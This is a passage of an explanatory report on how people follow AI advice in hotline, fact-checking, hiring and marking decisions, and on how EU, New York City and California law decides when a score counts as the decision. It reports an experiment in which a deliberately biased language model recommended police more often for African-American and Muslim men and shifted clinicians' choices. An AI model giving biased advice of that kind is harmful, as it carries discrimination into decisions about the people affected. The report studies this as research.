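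The participants were 438 clinicians from US and Canadian hospitals and 516 people without medical expertise. Each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental-health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as white or African-American and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

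One group received no AI advice, and the others received advice from a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model favoured medical help, the instruction version recommended it and the flag version showed no flag.

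Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts were significantly more likely to call the police on African-American or Muslim men. With biased instructions, the clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. For example, if clinicians called the police on 40% of white men, they would call the police on about 51% of African-American men in the same situation. The effects on non-experts were similar or slightly larger. With biased flags, neither group showed a significant bias.

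Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their own unbiased judgement. The next table suggests a less favourable explanation. It shows how many times higher the odds of calling the police were when the AI pointed towards that choice.

| | Instruction, unbiased AI | Instruction, biased AI | Flag, unbiased AI | Flag, biased AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
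| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Non-experts hardly reacted to flags from either model, so the biased flags did no harm, but they would probably have disregarded accurate warnings too. Only the clinicians gave some weight to the unbiased model's flags while ignoring the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. The clinicians' response would be ideal, but the evidence for it is one moderate effect (95% interval for the odds ratio 1.04 to 2.38, where 1 means no effect).

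The experiment also can't show which form leads to better decisions, because the callers were fictitious and nobody knew which of them would have become violent. It shows only that instructions have more influence than flags, and that this influence carries bias with it. Part of the difference may also arise because a missing flag is much easier to overlook than a sentence recommending medical help.

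Unbiased people in this experiment made biased choices on a machine's advice, and the clinicians did so despite their training. The résumé experiment had a similar result, with people passing on most of an AI's racial bias.

### When a verdict is worth showing

The fact-checking experiments allow a rough estimate of how good an AI must be before a verdict is better than evidence. Let q be the share of cases on which the AI is right. Using the DeepMind figures, people's accuracy would be

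with evidence: 0.793q + 0.64(1 − q)

with reasoning and a judgement: 0.86q + 0.45(1 − q)

Si and colleagues' figures give similar formulas for passages and explanations. The table compares all four with an AI working alone, which is right with probability q.

| AI alone is right | DeepMind, evidence | DeepMind, judgement | Si, passages | Si, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 70% | 69% | 66% |
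| 70% | 75% | 74% | 72% | 71% |
| 80% | 76% | 78% | 74% | 77% |
| 90% | 78% | 82% | 77% | 82% |

By the DeepMind figures, people do better with a verdict than with evidence once the AI is right about 74% of the time, and the AI alone does better than people with either display at about 76%. By Si's figures, the thresholds are about 70% and 73%. Showing people a verdict is therefore the most accurate option only in a narrow range. Below that range, people do better with evidence, and above it, the AI is mostly more accurate without them.

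These thresholds are approximate because the calculation assumes that people respond the same way however good the AI is, and because the DeepMind figures come from unusually hard sentences. People would be more accurate on easier ones, whichever display they saw. However, the general pattern fits what Jain and colleagues found across their full set of sentences. As the AI's confidence rose, people became more accurate with some fuller displays than with evidence only, but the AI alone was more accurate still.

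Showing a verdict therefore makes most sense when the AI is reliably better than the assessor but an institution still wants a person to decide. In that case, withholding the verdict to protect the assessor's independence would reduce accuracy, by about six percentage points for Agarwal's participants.

Time matters as well as accuracy. At the speeds in Si's experiment, checking 400 claims takes about 17 hours with passages and 7 hours with explanations. Raw information protects independent judgement only if people have time to read it. If an institution can't spare the extra ten hours, its staff may skim the passages or ignore them, as the DeepMind raters may have done with plain search results.

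Selecting evidence for assessors saves them time, but it involves interpretation, as highlighting a career gap does. Assessors can more easily check whether a quotation is genuine than notice what is missing. An institution can reduce this risk by having the system look for evidence on both sides and letting assessors open the full file. It should also test the selection for bias, as it would test a score.

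An instruction, like the insurance company's "do not invite", also includes a decision about how to weigh the possible mistakes. In the emergency experiment, these were sending paramedics to a violent man or police to a harmless one. Where an agency has openly decided how to weigh such mistakes, as Kentucky's legislature did for bail, an instruction can make decisions follow the policy. If nobody has made that choice deliberately, a flag or a probability at least leaves it to the assessor.

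### From paid raters to teachers and recruiters

Like teachers and recruiters, paid raters make many similar judgements in a row, have limited time for each, and see the software's output while deciding. But a rater who marks a sentence wrongly doesn't have to deal with a parent's complaint or an unfilled job. The updated meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited on online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants did, so results from paid raters may understate how much professionals can benefit. That comparison was exploratory, and the two groups usually did different tasks.

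Skilled and motivated people can do well even when they see an AI's answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players competing in teams. On bonus questions, each team agreed on an answer, then saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and could change its answer. Teams with AI did better than either the people or the AIs alone. They missed a correct AI suggestion in 3.9% of cases and dropped a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%.

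When one AI agreed with the players' wrong answer and the other was right, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. The AIs' confidence was almost useless for settling disagreements between people and AI. Explanations that cited particular clues in the question made teams more willing to give up a wrong answer, which again suggests that specific evidence is more useful than a percentage. Unlike these players, though, few teachers or recruiters discuss each decision with colleagues or learn the right answer minutes later.

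Professionals do not necessarily use AI well. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave radiologists either AI predictions or contextual information that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading.

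The biggest difference between fact-checking and hiring is the task. A fact-checker can find a page that settles how many moons Neptune has, but a recruiter with well-chosen evidence still has to predict whether an applicant will be a good claims handler, and formulas tend to beat people at such predictions. Routing is also harder in hiring, because an employer that never learns how rejected applicants would have done can't check whether "90% confident" means right nine times in ten.

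Marking is closer to fact-checking than to handling emergency calls, because software can quote the lines of an essay that bear on each criterion and the teacher can compare them with the marking guide. But this evidence may not be enough when it appears next to a suggested mark. The Greek teachers had a checklist showing which answers were correct, yet when the suggested mark was too harsh, they corrected only about half of the error. A school could test whether the evidence helps by showing some teachers the quoted lines and the suggested mark, showing others only the lines, and having senior examiners mark a sample of the same scripts.

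## When the law treats a score as the decision

Schools and employers that use scoring software usually say that the scores are advice and that a person makes the decision. Several laws impose duties for automated decisions that they don't impose for human ones, so courts and regulators have had to work out when a score counts as the decision.

Suppose the recruiter at the insurance company sees a match score of 2 out of 5 beside an applicant's name, opens her file for ten seconds and rejects her. The recruiter was free to invite her to an interview, but ten seconds is barely enough to read the top of a résumé. The law may treat this as the recruiter's decision or the software's, depending on where the company is and often on how much the recruiter relied on the score.

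### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading European case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that sells lenders scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

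Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA's legal defence was that its credit score merely prepares the bank's decision, so SCHUFA decides nothing and Article 22 doesn't apply to it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will pay. SCHUFA's calculation was automated, and it affected OQ significantly because the referring German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If the recipient draws strongly on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision.

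The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the bank alone had made a decision, OQ would have had to ask the bank, which generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores, and SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation.

Such scoring is therefore lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The law firm Bristows points out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the judgment extends Article 22 to companies that supply scores for others to act on. A company that sells match scores to employers could be in the same position as SCHUFA.

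### What counts as drawing strongly on a score

The Court set no threshold. It said both that the lender "draws strongly" on the score and that the score plays "a determining role". As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, the Court relied on the German court's account of how banks use the scores.

A high rejection rate among low scorers is weaker evidence of the score's influence in hiring than in lending. If a bank grants most loans but refuses almost everyone with a low score, the score may well be the reason. An employer that interviews 20 of 400 applicants rejects 95% of them, and would reject about 95% of those who scored 2 even if the scores were random and its recruiters never looked at them. A large difference in rejection rates between high and low scorers doesn't prove that the score was the reason either, since the university's admissions decisions matched scores that its officers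 could not have seen.

Better evidence would compare similar applicants who received different scores, either because the scores were assigned at random, as in the admissions experiment, or because the applicants fell on opposite sides of a cut-off, as in Kentucky. Few claimants can get such data. They may find it easier to get the software's own records, which could show how often recruiters open low-scoring files, how long they spend on them and how often they invite the applicant anyway. The company's instructions also matter, for example if they require a recruiter to get a manager's approval before inviting someone with a score of 2.

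Later cases have not made the test much more precise. In one, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, but the case did not concern how much reliance on a score is enough for it to count as the decision.

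An Austrian case about job centres is closer to hiring. Software sorted jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chance of finding work, and a counsellor made the final decision. A lower court accepted that the decision was therefore human. Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside, because whether the decision was human depended on how far the computed result determined what counsellors did.

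The insurance company's applicant could argue that her rejection was effectively automated. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone who can change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A ten-second look probably fails that standard. If an outside supplier produced the score, she could also argue that the supplier had already made the decision. But she would then need evidence beyond her own case of what recruiters usually do with a 2.

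Article 22 may soon change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the European Commission's proposed revision moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) keeps the prohibition but clarifies that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would help an employer with 400 applications. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and The Brussels Times reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides agree on a text.

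### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act mostly avoids the question of reliance by classifying systems according to their intended purpose. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes deciding who gets into a school or university, marking students' work, detecting forbidden behaviour during tests, filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. (A detector that checks coursework for AI writing is a less certain case, since the list mentions only tests.)

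Article 6 exempts some systems that don't materially influence decisions, such as those that only do preparatory work, but it never exempts a system that profiles people. A match score evaluates an applicant using her personal data, which is profiling. The insurance company's software would therefore be high-risk no matter how long the recruiter spent on the file.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table below lists what those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and what each ability might mean for the recruiter.

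| Ability required by Article 14 | What the recruiter might need |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for faults | Figures on how often people with a 2 have done well in the job |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training on people's tendency to accept a score without checking it |
| Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what "match" predicts and how a 2 differs from a 3 |
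| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Freedom to invite someone with a 2 without getting into trouble |
| Intervene or stop the system | A way to switch off the scores for a vacancy where they look wrong |

Article 26 adds duties for the organisation using the system, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These rules concern what people are able to do, and neither article sets a share of errors they must catch. A company could train its recruiters well, give them full authority and still employ one who rejects candidates in ten seconds. It would be hard to call that a breach of Article 14, although a regulator could ask whether a recruiter with 400 files and one afternoon has the necessary support. Awareness alone also seems a weak protection, because the professionals in Gaudeul's experiment followed a discriminatory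 AI as readily as a fair one despite an explicit warning.

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies to employers or schools. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) that the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

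Systems already on the market before December 2027 fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly after that date. If the insurance company bought its software in November 2027 and the supplier never changed the design significantly, Article 14 might never apply. Systems intended for public authorities, which probably include those built for state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Omnibus also relaxed a duty already in force. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop it.

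### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers hiring software that issues a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation, and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that employers may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias and they have given the required notices. The audit compares the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity.

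The department's rules define "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. Consumer Reports lists the three situations that qualify: the output is the only factor in the decision, it is the most important of several factors, or the employer uses it to override a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

If the score of 2 mattered more to the recruiter than anything else in the file, the law covers the insurance company. But this test is easiest to apply when an employer combines its criteria with a formula, and this recruiter only formed an impression. Even with a formula, the test can give odd results. A company that gives the match score a weight of 30%, and a written test and experience 35% each, falls outside the definition. If it changes the weights to 36%, 32% and 32%, it falls inside, although the score's influence has barely changed.

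The applicant would gain little from being covered by the law. The employer must tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance and publish a summary of the audit, but it doesn't have to reread her file or explain her score of 2. Fines start at $500 (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*).

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, which makes compliance very hard to measure. For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found published audits for 18 and the required notices for 13. Some of the 373 without a published audit may not have used such software, and others may have concluded that theirs didn't substantially assist anyone. The title refers to the fact that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer is exempt or in breach.

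Enforcement has not cleared up the uncertainty. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential ones. The auditors also criticised how the department handled complaints, which matters because applicants rarely know that software has scored them. The department agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

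### California's test of human involvement

The California Privacy Protection Agency first proposed a much broader rule. It covered technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially facilitates" it, for example by producing a score that a reviewer uses as a primary factor. The insurance company's software would probably have met that definition.

The final rules cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, says the agency narrowed the definition after broad criticism. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

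These conditions require more than a person clicking "reject". The recruiter may meet the first and third, but can hardly have analysed a full application in ten seconds. However, the rules set no minimum time, and the company could reply that the recruiter immediately saw that the applicant lacked a licence the job requires.

If the recruiter's review doesn't count, a business covered by California's privacy law must tell applicants about the technology before using it and give them information about it on request. It must also let them opt out unless an exception applies, such as when it offers an appeal to a human reviewer. Companies that already use such technology for decisions like hiring must comply by 1 January 2027.

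### Proving how much someone relied on a score

How the recruiter treats the score of 2 can change the legal result. The table assumes that the company is in the relevant jurisdiction and that the AI Act and California's rules already apply.

| What happens to the applicant with a 2 | GDPR, Article 22 | New York City | California | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects her automatically | Applies | Applies | Applies | Applies |
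| Recruiter looks for ten seconds | Probably applies | Applies if the score counts most | Probably applies | Applies |
| Recruiter studies the file for ten minutes | Doubtful, unless a 2 almost always leads to rejection | Applies if the score still counts most | Probably doesn't apply | Applies |

A test of reliance is hard to apply because it depends on what would have happened with a different score, which nobody can observe for an individual. Suppose that recruiters reject 95 of every 100 applicants with a 2, and that an experiment shows they would reject 80 of the same 100 if the screen showed a 4. If a higher score never causes a rejection, the 2 made the difference for 15 people, but nobody can tell which 15. For any one of the 95 rejected applicants, the chance that she would have got an interview with a 4 is 15 in 95, or about one in six. A court that looked at the 95% rejection rate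 would probably find strong reliance, but one that looked at the one-in-six chance might not.

The employer holds most of the evidence and has reasons not to collect more. Running this experiment would show the employer how far its recruiters depend on the score, but it would also create evidence that the law covers the employer. Collecting signs of human involvement would be safer for the employer. For example, the software could keep the "reject" button inactive until the file has been open for two minutes, though this would not show that the recruiter had read it.

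A law that applies only when a score dominates the decision would also leave weaker influence unregulated, such as the bias that professionals in Gaudeul's study picked up from an AI they followed only weakly. The AI Act's approach would cover such bias, but it would impose duties even on employers whose recruiters hardly look at the score.

### The case for human review as a safeguard

Employers and developers have good arguments for treating decisions with human review differently. One is that hiring software sorts, filters or scores applicants in some way almost everywhere, so a rule covering every tool that helps a recruiter would require paperwork for many harmless ones. The employers' group CalChamber (2025) objected that California's draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. Some commenters considered even the narrower definition too broad, but the agency disagreed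 in its published replies.

According to the National Law Review, companies can avoid California's compliance burdens if their decisions involve enough human review. Another argument for this exemption is that it gives them a reason to pay for a competent reviewer. If the same duties applied whether or not anyone read the file, a company could save money by dropping the recruiter. A recruiter can also explain the decision to the applicant afterwards.

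Suppliers can argue that they don't control how customers use a score. One employer may give a match score little weight while another rejects everyone who scores 2. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the supplier could be making automated decisions about the second employer's applicants but not the first's, even though it sent both the same scores. Suppliers could limit this risk through contracts and by checking how customers use their scores, but small suppliers may find that difficult.

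All of these arguments are much stronger if reviewers correct the software's mistakes, which the Greek teachers and the people screening résumés often failed to do. California's conditions of knowledge, other information and authority are sensible, but its rules don't mention time. Having time may have helped Allegheny's hotline workers avoid blindly following wrong scores.

An employer that wants to rely on human review could test it by adding fictitious applicants to the recruiters' queue, including some strong candidates with a score of 2, and counting how many of those strong candidates get an interview.
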